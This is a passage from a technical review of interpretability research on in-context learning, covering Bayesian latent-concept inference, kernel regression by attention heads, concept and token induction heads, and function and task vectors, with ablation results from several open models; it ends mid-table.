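To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a small dataset called GINC from five hidden Markov models. It had 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained transformers on it and tested them with up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations.

When the training data came from a single concept, additional demonstrations did not help. In-context learning also failed when the transitions between tokens were random, even though the training data contained every possible transition, so variety alone was not enough. These results are good evidence that, in this setting, a model learns from demonstrations because its training text had latent concepts to infer.

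Transformers also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. They could select a known concept in context but not learn a new one. This is a problem for prompts like the sentiment prompt, since a model is unlikely to have seen texts in which "bar" follows complaints. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might have separate parts for content and form. A model could then combine a familiar distinction with a general operation, such as copying, even if it had never seen the two together.

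LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, did better than transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens each, they reached 95.8%, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. So inferring a latent concept doesn't inherently require attention. We also can't tell from the theory alone which heads in a transformer do it, or whether heads do it at all.

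Rearranging the same four demonstrations also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Order can matter in a hidden Markov model because the hidden state carries over from one demonstration to the next, whereas in the capitals example the product of the likelihoods is the same in any order. Imperfect training could also produce such differences in accuracy.

### Comparing the query with each demonstration

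Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, objected that this theory does not explain how a transformer could carry out the inference. Computing the prediction directly from the hidden Markov model takes a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the number of demonstrations, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They proposed that the model compares the query with each demonstration and averages the labels by similarity:

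$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i e(y_i)\, K(x, x_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}.$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of demonstration $i$, and $e(y_i)$ is a vector with a one in the position for $y_i$ and zeros elsewhere. The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. Statisticians call this method kernel regression.

Suppose the query in the sentiment prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to the complaint about the soup, 0.6 to the one about the damp room and 0.1 to each of the two compliments. The complaints contribute 1.4 of the total 1.6, so "bar" gets 0.875 and "foo" gets 0.125. The model can calculate this without any prior knowledge of what "bar" means.

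An attention head computes almost the same thing:

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i)}.$$

An attention head performs kernel regression with $\exp(q \cdot k_i)$ as the kernel if the values $v_i$ encode the labels, the keys $k_i$ encode the meanings of the inputs, and the query vector $q$ encodes the meaning of the query. Earlier layers would have to compute these meanings, but a single layer could then compare the query with all the demonstrations, however many there are.

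Han and colleagues proved, under assumptions borrowed from Xie and colleagues, that a kernel of this kind approximates the Bayesian prediction as the number of demonstrations grows. Some error remains no matter how many demonstrations there are, and its size depends on how much the task's text differs from the pretraining text.

However, the two accounts make different predictions when there are few demonstrations. Kernel regression can return only labels that are in the prompt. For Turkey it would return a mixture of Paris and Canberra, while inferring the whole task gives Ankara. Kernel regression is therefore a candidate mechanism for classification but not, on its own, for abstractive tasks like naming capitals.

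Han and colleagues looked for this mechanism in GPT-J, a pretrained model with six billion parameters and 448 attention heads. On a sentiment task, heads at the last token placed noticeable attention on the label tokens of the demonstrations. For each head, Han and colleagues computed the weighted vote using the highest attention weight within each demonstration in place of $K$. The best head's votes matched the model's own answers 89.2% of the time. On five other tasks, the best head for each task reached between 63% and 84%.

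Picking the best of 448 heads makes some agreement likely by chance, especially with only two labels. Han and colleagues also found, by decoding, that the keys encoded information about the inputs and the values encoded the labels, but they did not ablate or patch any head. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced gives causal evidence for a similar mechanism.

Han and colleagues note that kernel regression doesn't explain why the order of the demonstrations matters, since the formula gives the same result for any order. They also note that it doesn't explain why models often do well even when the demonstrations have random labels, since a vote among random labels should be random too. Concept inference explains this result better, because the inputs and the format also provide evidence about the task.

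### A transformer built to infer a latent variable

The objection about depth applies to only one way of doing the calculation. If the model treats demonstrations as independent, their evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. In the capitals example, the log-odds of "capital" start at −1.4 nats from the prior. France adds 0 and Australia adds 4.5, which gives 3.1 nats, or odds of about 22 to 1. An attention layer can average over all positions at once, so it could in principle collect this evidence in a single step.

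D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, worked out a construction of this kind for an artificial task. Each new token in a sequence depends on just one of the $m$ tokens before it. The process chooses at random how far back to look, and looks back by $g$ positions with probability $\lambda_g$. A fixed table $\pi$ then gives the probability of each next token:

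$$P(y_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, \pi(y_{t-g}, y_t).$$

The table is the same for all sequences, so the model can store it in its weights. The probabilities $\lambda_g$ are the latent variable, which differs between sequences and which the model has to infer from the context. The best possible prediction uses their posterior mean, which has no simple formula.

D'Angelo and Flammarion showed that a transformer with three layers, one head in each and no MLPs can approximate this average:

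1. In the first layer, each token attends to the $m$ tokens before it, and its attention weights equal the probability that each of them produced it. If the table gives the current token a probability of 0.6 after the previous token and 0.2 after the one before that, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The head stores them in separate slots.
2. The second layer averages these weights over the sequence. Suppose the averages are 0.7 and 0.3.
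3. The third layer multiplies the averages by a learned constant $\beta$ and applies the softmax function. With $\beta = 5$, this gives estimates of 0.88 and 0.12 for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The head uses them as attention weights on the most recent tokens, and the output matrix applies the table to the result.

This calculation is one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to quantities that must stay positive and sum to one. The step starts with all $m$ positions equally likely.

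D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that the estimate agrees with the Bayesian one to first order when there is little evidence. The two estimates diverge for longer sequences, but a few more steps bring them much closer. Stopping early works better than running the method until it converges, because at convergence it gives the single best-fitting set of probabilities and does not account for the remaining uncertainty.

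They also trained transformers from scratch on the task. The trained models' predictions and attention patterns closely matched the construction, and deeper models performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

This construction shows that approximate Bayesian inference can fit into a fixed number of layers, at least for this task. But its latent variable concerns only which positions matter, so it doesn't show how a language model would represent "capital" or recognise it from Paris and Canberra.

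### Bayesian predictions from different circuits

A model's predictions can match a Bayesian predictor's without showing how the model computes them. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the usual training loss already favours models that find simple explanations of their context. Many different circuits could find such explanations.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two such circuits in small two-layer transformers. They trained each network on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, each with ten states and its own transition probabilities.

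When there were few chains, the network memorised their tables and identified which chain had produced the current sequence. The first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states, and the second layer's attention head averaged these codes over the whole sequence. An MLP combined this average with the current state to predict the next state. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the average with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed that chain's table, which is causal evidence that the average encoded which task it was.

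With more than about 94 chains, the network instead developed an induction head, which averaged over all the earlier continuations of the current state. For an intermediate number of chains, up to an estimated 7,000, it switched to memorisation after longer training.

Each circuit closely approximated a Bayesian predictor. One predictor assumed that the sequence came from one of the training chains, and the other assumed that it came from a chain drawn from a much broader distribution. A head that matches identical tokens can therefore produce nearly ideal Bayesian predictions, so a good Bayesian fit is not evidence against the copying account. Gibson and colleagues also showed that, with some architectures, the circuit that averages pairs can predict new chains optimally, in which case either circuit could produce the same behaviour.

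### N-gram counting in formal languages

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024) trained transformers on a task with an obvious latent structure and found signs that they relied on token matching. Each context contained 10 to 20 strings from an artificial language. A random automaton, a machine with up to 12 hidden states, generated each language, and the machine's current state determined which symbols could come next. The test languages were new to the model.

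In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, Akyürek and colleagues found a mechanism closer to an induction head than to tracking the automaton's state. The heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which gave later layers access to the two preceding tokens. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the last two tokens. It did not appear to select positions where the automaton had been in the same state, as a model that had inferred the automaton could do.

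The predictions of a larger, 12-layer transformer also resembled those of an n-gram model, which counts what followed earlier copies of the last few tokens. Akyürek and colleagues measured the resemblance by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Compared with the 12-layer transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Network that learned to combine n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
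| Model that counts what followed the last two tokens | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that explicitly infers the automaton | 0.31 |
| True language | 0.36 |

This is evidence that transformers can solve a task with latent structure largely by counting. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian inference, because no comparison included the ideal Bayesian predictor, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently for these languages. Even that predictor would differ from the true language after a short context. Probes could also detect whether two positions shared a hidden state, and did so better from the transformers' activations than from those of the other architectures, but this doesn't show that the transformers used the information.

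The task also differs from the one Xie and colleagues studied. Their models selected among five concepts seen in training, while these transformers were given a new language every time, so they had no memorised concept to select. Gibson and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained on enough different sources will learn to count. Capitals and sentiment are closer to the task Xie and colleagues studied, since a pretrained language model's training data contains many examples of both.

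### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests several pretrained models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test doesn't require access to a model's internals. It applies to exchangeable data, such as tosses of a biased coin, where the order carries no information.

A Bayesian predictor can sample more coin tosses from its own predictions, add them to its data and predict again. The sampled tosses contain no new evidence, so its prediction must stay the same on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For example, a predictor that starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and is given 15 heads in 50 tosses puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 16/52, or 0.308. Sampling a head raises this to 0.321, and sampling a tail lowers it to 0.302. The average, weighted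 by the probability of sampling each, is still 0.308.

Falck and colleagues gave the models 50 simulated tosses and let them generate more. When the models generated 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, even over short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data described patients' symptoms and diseases in words.

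A second test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more data. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference would predict, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the predicted rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

They acknowledge that small errors accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, its chance of doing so at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore put more weight on short continuations, where accumulated errors are a less plausible explanation for the failures with normally distributed numbers.

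Another reply is that demonstrations may not be exchangeable under the pretraining distribution. Xie and colleagues point out that they are not independent under it, so a model that performed perfect Bayesian inference for that distribution could treat their order as informative and fail the martingale test. Failing the test doesn't show that the model has no posterior over concepts. It is still a good reason to distrust the model's predictions when order is known to be irrelevant, as in a clinical trial.

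A method can also infer a latent variable without being exactly Bayesian, as D'Angelo and Flammarion's one-step estimate does on long sequences. The test is therefore much stronger evidence against exact Bayesian inference than against inference of latent concepts. All three of Falck and colleagues' datasets also required the models to estimate a rate or an average from noisy data, which is a different problem from recognising a familiar task such as naming capitals.

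## Heads that match and copy meanings rather than tokens

A model can't translate a list of words by copying their tokens. The French *pommes de terre* and the English "potatoes" share no tokens and differ in how many they have. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy the meaning of a whole word, which they called concept induction heads. In their account, these heads work in parallel with token induction heads, which copy one token at a time.

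The idea comes from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that recognises whole words. People with deep dyslexia have lost the first route but can still reach the meanings of words. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

In this work, a concept is a word or name that usually spans several tokens, such as "waxwing" or "Paul Chambers". The word appears in the prompt, and only its meaning is latent. The Bayesian account uses a broader notion of latent concept, which can be the rule behind a whole series of demonstrations.

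### Scoring heads by what they copy

To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a run of random tokens comes before a word and then repeats. The invented example below is much shorter than theirs. The slash stands for a line break, and the model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing".

```
Intact:     tree of 7 waxwing / tree of 7 w
Corrupted:  cold by up under if no / tree of 7 w
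```

After the final "w" of the intact prompt, the model can predict "ax" because it has already seen "waxwing" after the same three tokens. The corrupted prompt has new random tokens in its first half, so it contains no "waxwing" to copy. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output at the second "7" of the intact prompt and patched it into the same position in the corrupted one. They then measured how much the probability of "ax" rose after the final "w". The concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the average rise over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of 1,024 names and other terms:

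$$\text{ConceptCopying}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\big[P_{\ell h}(c_2) - P(c_2)\big].$$

Here $P$ is a probability in the corrupted run, $P_{\ell h}$ is the same probability after the patch, and $c_2$ is the second token of the word. For the token copying score, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of random token sequences replaces the words, and the measurement concerns the first token of each:

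$$\text{TokenCopying}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big[P_{\ell h}(r_1) - P(r_1)\big].$$

The concept copying score depends on what Feucht and colleagues call the "next-next" token, which is two places after the patched position. A head that had copied only "w" would not help predict "ax", since the "w" is already in the corrupted prompt. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head's output at "7" must have contained information about the word beyond its first token.

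Feucht and colleagues tested whether such heads simply copy any two or three tokens in a row by measuring how much each head promoted the second token of a random sequence. In all four models they studied, the largest effect was at most a third as large as for real names. They considered this preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

The effects are small even for real names. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b scored about ten times higher than the next one, but patching it raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average. The score is therefore more useful for ranking heads than for judging how much each one contributes.

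A high score also doesn't show whether a head copies a word's meaning or just its full spelling, because either would help to predict "ax". The random tokens before the word repeat exactly, so the head could have found the word by ordinary token matching rather than by its meaning.

### Where concept heads attend

Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When a model is about to copy the word, token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept heads tend to attend to "ane", the last token. Earlier research found that models gather information about a multi-token word at its last token, so a head that copies the whole word would be expected to read from there.

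Feucht and colleagues measured this with a last-token matching score, the average attention from the position just before the repeated word to the last token of its first occurrence. They weighted attention by the size of the value vector at each position, because heads often attend to unimportant tokens whose values add almost nothing. In Llama-2-7b, this score had a correlation of 0.44 with concept copying, while attention to the next token had a correlation of 0.63 with token copying. Both relationships were noisy but statistically significant in all four models.

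Mostly different heads ranked highly on the two copying scores. Across heads, the scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. The top concept heads were mainly in early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. But every model had a few heads that ranked highly on both. The third-highest token head in Llama-2-7b also attended to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

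In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop out of token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. But concept heads don't seem to need a strong token-copying circuit to start from, since they also formed in the HAPAX model of Şahin and colleagues.

### Ablating each set of heads

To see what the heads contribute, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the first nine answers filled in, and had them produce the first token of the tenth. Depending on the task, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. For nonsense copying, both lists contained the same random tokens. They then mean-ablated increasing numbers of the top concept heads or the top token heads.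 The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | accuracy falls | little change |
| Synonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Nonsense copying | little change | accuracy collapses |
| English copying | little change | little change |
| Capitalising English words | little change | little change |

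Together, the translation and nonsense results rule out the explanation that ablation does more damage to harder tasks, because translation can't be both harder and easier than copying nonsense. English copying survives either ablation, presumably because either route is enough on its own.

Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, with some exceptions. Capitalisation in Llama-3-8b seemed to depend on both kinds of head, and ablating concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also reduced accuracy on nonsense copying.

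Pythia-6.9b fit this pattern less well. As in the other models, ablating its concept heads harmed tasks that depend on meaning more than it harmed literal copying. But ablating its token heads also lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They point out that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the others, and suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated yet. This is a guess, since there were only four models and they differ in other ways too.

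When Feucht and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Llama-2-7b with single-token French words, ablating concept heads harmed translation less than it had with words of two or three tokens. Concept heads and token heads still had different effects, but token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. This matters for few-shot classification, where the labels are often single tokens such as "foo" and "bar".

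### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues also asked the models to repeat whole sentences with the top 32 token heads ablated. One sentence describes a commentator who rereads his notes on a poet's lines and notices that he has borrowed "a kind of opalescent light" from the poet. Llama-2-7b kept this image but rearranged the sentence and left out the phrase "not without pleasure". When asked to repeat a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b instead wrote a list comprehension, a more compact way to build the same list.

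The other examples were less faithful. OLMo-2-7b wrote that the speaker had reread the poet's lines, but in the original he rereads his own comments. Pythia-6.9b dropped the image of borrowed light and added that the speaker agreed with his comments, although it copied more closely when only 16 heads were ablated. Llama-3-8b was the only one of the four models to write code equivalent to the original.

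With 32 token heads ablated, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of the words when asked to write out an entire English list. English copying had survived in the earlier numbered-list test, but there nine correct items were already in place and the model had to supply only one token. These examples show that a model can lose exact wording while keeping much of the meaning, but they are individual outputs, and Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because the effect was clearest at that number.

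### Meanings shared between languages

Patching between translation prompts gives the best evidence that concept heads copy meaning rather than spelling. In one experiment, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of a Spanish word, and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. Each prompt had five demonstrations. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of the top concept heads from the end of the source prompt into the end of the target prompt.

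If the source word meant "child", Llama-2-7b now tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the meaning of the answer but not its language. A head that copied the letters or tokens of the Spanish word could not easily have had this effect. Results were similar for Llama-3-8b and for other combinations of languages, though the strength of the effect varied.

In Llama-2-7b, the patch worked best with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, or roughly 8%. Carrying a word's meaning therefore seems to depend on more than one or two heads.

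The weights of these heads provide further evidence. In a follow-up, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, combined the value and output matrices of the same number of concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

$$L = \sum_{(\ell,h)} W_O^{(\ell,h)}\, W_V^{(\ell,h)}.$$

Multiplying a word's activation by $L$ keeps mainly the information that these heads would copy. The researchers solved analogies by adding and subtracting the resulting vectors, as in Athens − Greece + China. They counted an analogy as solved if the correct word's vector, here Beijing's, was the closest to the result among all the words in the task. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the original activations. A matrix made from token heads worked better for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding".

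An analogy of this kind could answer the capitals prompt, since Paris − France + Kenya should be close to Nairobi. The result shows that the information these heads copy includes regular relations between countries and capitals. It doesn't show that a model uses these relations to work out a task from demonstrations, because the researchers chose the words and did the subtraction themselves.

### Copying a meaning and inferring a task

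At the final arrow of the capitals prompt, a concept head could copy the meaning of "Kenya" from the previous word. That meaning alone wouldn't determine that the answer should be Kenya's capital rather than its currency or largest lake. Antonyms pose the same problem, because copying the meaning of "enlarge" doesn't determine whether the answer should be a synonym or an opposite.

In translation, FV heads seem to supply the target language. When Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of FV heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the same German word into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads does the reverse. Ablation alone would not have revealed this difference, because translation needs both the meaning and the language, so removing either set of heads damages it.

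Concept heads and FV heads aren't completely separate. In both Llama models, the same head has the highest concept score and the highest FV score. Patching FV heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one didn't change the language to Italian. Patching FV heads worked best for the languages where patching concept heads worked worst.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied the translation of whole sentences in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They corrupted the demonstrations in some prompts by using correct translations in a mixture of wrong languages, and in others by using translations in the right language that were unrelated to the original sentences. Lasnier and colleagues then patched in each head's average output from intact prompts to see which heads restored the right answer.

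The top-ranked heads for the two corruptions were mostly different. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for each had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.13, so about 23% of each set was also in the other, compared with about 5% for sets chosen at random.

The average output of the second set, like a function vector, is closer to an instruction to preserve meaning than to the meaning of any one sentence, so these heads differ from concept heads, though they might look similar. When Lasnier and colleagues added such averages from about 1% of heads in each set to a prompt with no demonstrations or instructions, the model translated about as well as when told explicitly to translate. The task of translation therefore has two separable parts, both distinct from the meaning of the sentence to be translated.

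### Choosing between successors of the same token

Concept heads change what a model copies. A related problem is where to copy from when a token has had several different successors. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, matching "San" alone can't determine which city comes next. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found that some induction heads use the wider context to pick out one successor, while others attend to all the successors about equally.

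They tested this with random tokens arranged in blocks. For example, the blocks *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a* contain the same tokens in different orders. *a* follows *c* in the second block, but *b* follows it in the third. A model given the blocks in random order must identify the current block before it can predict the next token. The main experiment used four blocks of eight tokens, each repeated eight times. In a harder version, the blocks also formed larger repeating sequences, so the model could predict the start of the next block if it identified the larger sequence.

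Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence within a single prompt. Saanum and colleagues identified induction heads by their prefix-matching scores and found that some in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of block, while those in earlier layers generally did not. Setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely damaged the largest model's, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

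Other heads seem to supply the context. Saanum and colleagues trained probes on each head's output to detect whether the current block was the same as the previous one. They called the heads with high probe accuracy "context matching heads". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of these was a previous-token head (head 4 in layer 13).

When Saanum and colleagues ablated this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose the successor from the right block. This suggests that the ablated head passes on more than the identity of the previous token, since otherwise the induction head should have had trouble finding successors at all. They suggest that a chain of such heads can pass information forward one position at a time, giving later heads access to a longer stretch of context.

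Ablating all the context matching heads also lowered the models' accuracy much more than ablating random heads. This is weaker evidence for the role of context, because these heads include some that the basic induction circuit may also need. The main findings held in four other models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

No token in the prompt names the current block, but the tokens before the current token usually identify the block. A head could therefore choose the right successor by matching two or more tokens instead of one, as in the n-gram mechanism that Akyürek and colleagues found. The experiment shows that induction heads can use context to choose between successors, but it does not show that they recognise anything more abstract than a longer matching sequence of tokens.

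Saanum and colleagues' sentences in ordinary English are more demanding in this respect. One mentions John Lennon and John Williams, then says the speaker doesn't like the Beatles and so focused more on John. To continue with "Williams", the model has to know that Lennon was a Beatle. Across 16 such sentences, each with the two options in both orders, induction heads that had adapted to the random blocks paid more attention to the right successor, while other induction heads showed no such preference. Saanum and colleagues report only attention for these sentences, so the heads' attention may reflect a choice already made elsewhere in the model.

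*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in novels, for a group of heads that attend to distant earlier occurrences of the current token. In a set of cases where these heads copied from the correct occurrence, it was usually preceded by a different token than the current one and usually wasn't the most recent. Longer token matches can't explain most of these cases, although this evidence too comes from observing the heads rather than intervening on them.

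In all of Saanum and colleagues' tests, the right answer had appeared in the prompt. They acknowledge that their circuit may be unable to learn an abstract relation from a few examples, as a model must do to get from "Kenya" to "Nairobi".

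## Function-vector heads and the case for a small specialised set

A model that has the meaning of "Kenya" at the final arrow still needs a signal for which task to perform. In 2023, Todd and colleagues supplied this signal artificially by computing one vector from about 2% of a model's attention heads and adding it to the residual stream. The model then named capitals without any demonstrations. Two years later, Yin and Steinhardt concluded that few-shot in-context learning depends mainly on these heads rather than on induction heads.

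### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues first averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to a prompt that contained only a query. When they did this at layer 12 of GPT-J, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then searched for the individual attention heads that carried the task information.

1. Run the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts for task $t$, each with ten correct demonstrations and a query. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, average the output at the final token:

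$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that France might go with Cairo and Japan with Paris. Such a prompt $\tilde p$ still contains countries and capitals in the usual format, but no longer shows how they are related.

3. Run the model on $\tilde p$, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

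$$\text{effect}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. If the probability of "Nairobi" rises from 0.10 to 0.14, the effect is 0.04.

4. Average the effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and then over all tasks. Yin and Steinhardt call the result the head's FV score.

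5. Take the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

6. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The set of heads is the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448. Adding more heads improved accuracy little on most tasks, though some continued to benefit. At the final token of a prompt, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

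### Performing a task without demonstrations

The main results were averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives accuracies in %.

| Model | Heads used | Shuffled answers | Shuffled, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
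| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so these figures show how much of its normal performance the vector restored. The average covers large differences between tasks. Given the vector but no demonstrations, GPT-J named the right capital in 83.2% of cases but gave the right past tense in only 19.7%.

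A function vector seems to need later layers to compute the answer, rather than just making certain words more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector directly into token probabilities, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, so the vector could have worked just by promoting the names of capitals. To test this, they constructed another vector that produced almost the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It restored only 29.0% of the answers on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original. The original vector also lost nearly all its effect when they added it in late layers, where a vector that only promoted words should still have worked.

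Antonyms also show that the model must do more than add a fixed offset to a word's encoding. A function vector can produce antonyms in both directions, from "big" to "small" and from "small" to "big". If the model did this by adding the same vector $v$ each time, adding $v$ twice would return the encoding of "big". Then $v$ would have to be zero, and the two words would have the same encoding.

### Task vectors

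Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect without selecting any heads. They proposed that the first $L$ layers compress the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$ and that the remaining layers apply $\theta$ to the query.

In one of their examples, the demonstrations pair "Apple" with "Red" and "Lime" with "Green". To extract $\theta$, they ended the prompt with a dummy query, "Plum", and took the entire residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. They then gave the model only "Corn" and an arrow, and replaced the stream at that arrow with $\theta$ at the same layer. If $\theta$ represents the task, the model should answer "Yellow". The dummy query kept information about corn out of the vector.

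On 18 tasks with single-token answers, this procedure retained about 80–90% of normal few-shot accuracy in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The best $L$ was a similar intermediate layer in all seven models.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts whose demonstrations showed a different task. With demonstrations of past tenses and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other mismatched pairs, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, so this is good evidence that by layer $L$ the model relies mainly on information already stored at the last position.

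The experiment gives little evidence of how many heads gather it, because a task vector contains everything that all heads and MLPs have added at that position up to layer $L$, whereas a function vector contains only the contributions of the selected heads. The task can also be hard to separate from the query. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the vectors that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the query, and proposes an extra training loss to make models form cleaner ones.

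### Comparing FV heads with induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared FV heads and induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 (7B). They gave every head an FV score and an induction score, and took the top 2% on each as the FV heads and induction heads. This is about 20 heads of each kind in the largest Pythia model and Llama 2 (7B), which have 1,024 heads each, and one of each kind in the smallest Pythia model, which has 48.

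The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be one to three heads out of 20. Some of the zero overlaps mean little, because four of the models have fewer than 150 heads and so at most three in each set. The FV heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers.

The FV and induction scores were nevertheless related. In most models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were at a similar percentile for FV score. Todd and colleagues had already seen this in GPT-J, where three of the ten FV heads had fairly high prefix-matching scores, between 0.31 and 0.56.

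### Ablation with and without exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads in each model, or about 10 to 205 heads out of 1,024. They calculated the FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so they tested whether the heads mattered for tasks that weren't used to select them.

When heads were selected by score alone, ablating the top FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating the top induction heads did, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads still did more damage than ablating random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. The effects of ablating FV heads and induction heads converged as more heads were removed, but by then the two sets had many heads in common.

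Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with exclusion. When removing heads by induction score, they spared the top 2% by FV score, and when removing heads by FV score, they spared the top 2% by induction score. They measured the effects on few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | about the same effect as random heads in models above one billion parameters | larger effect than removing FV heads in models above 345 million parameters |
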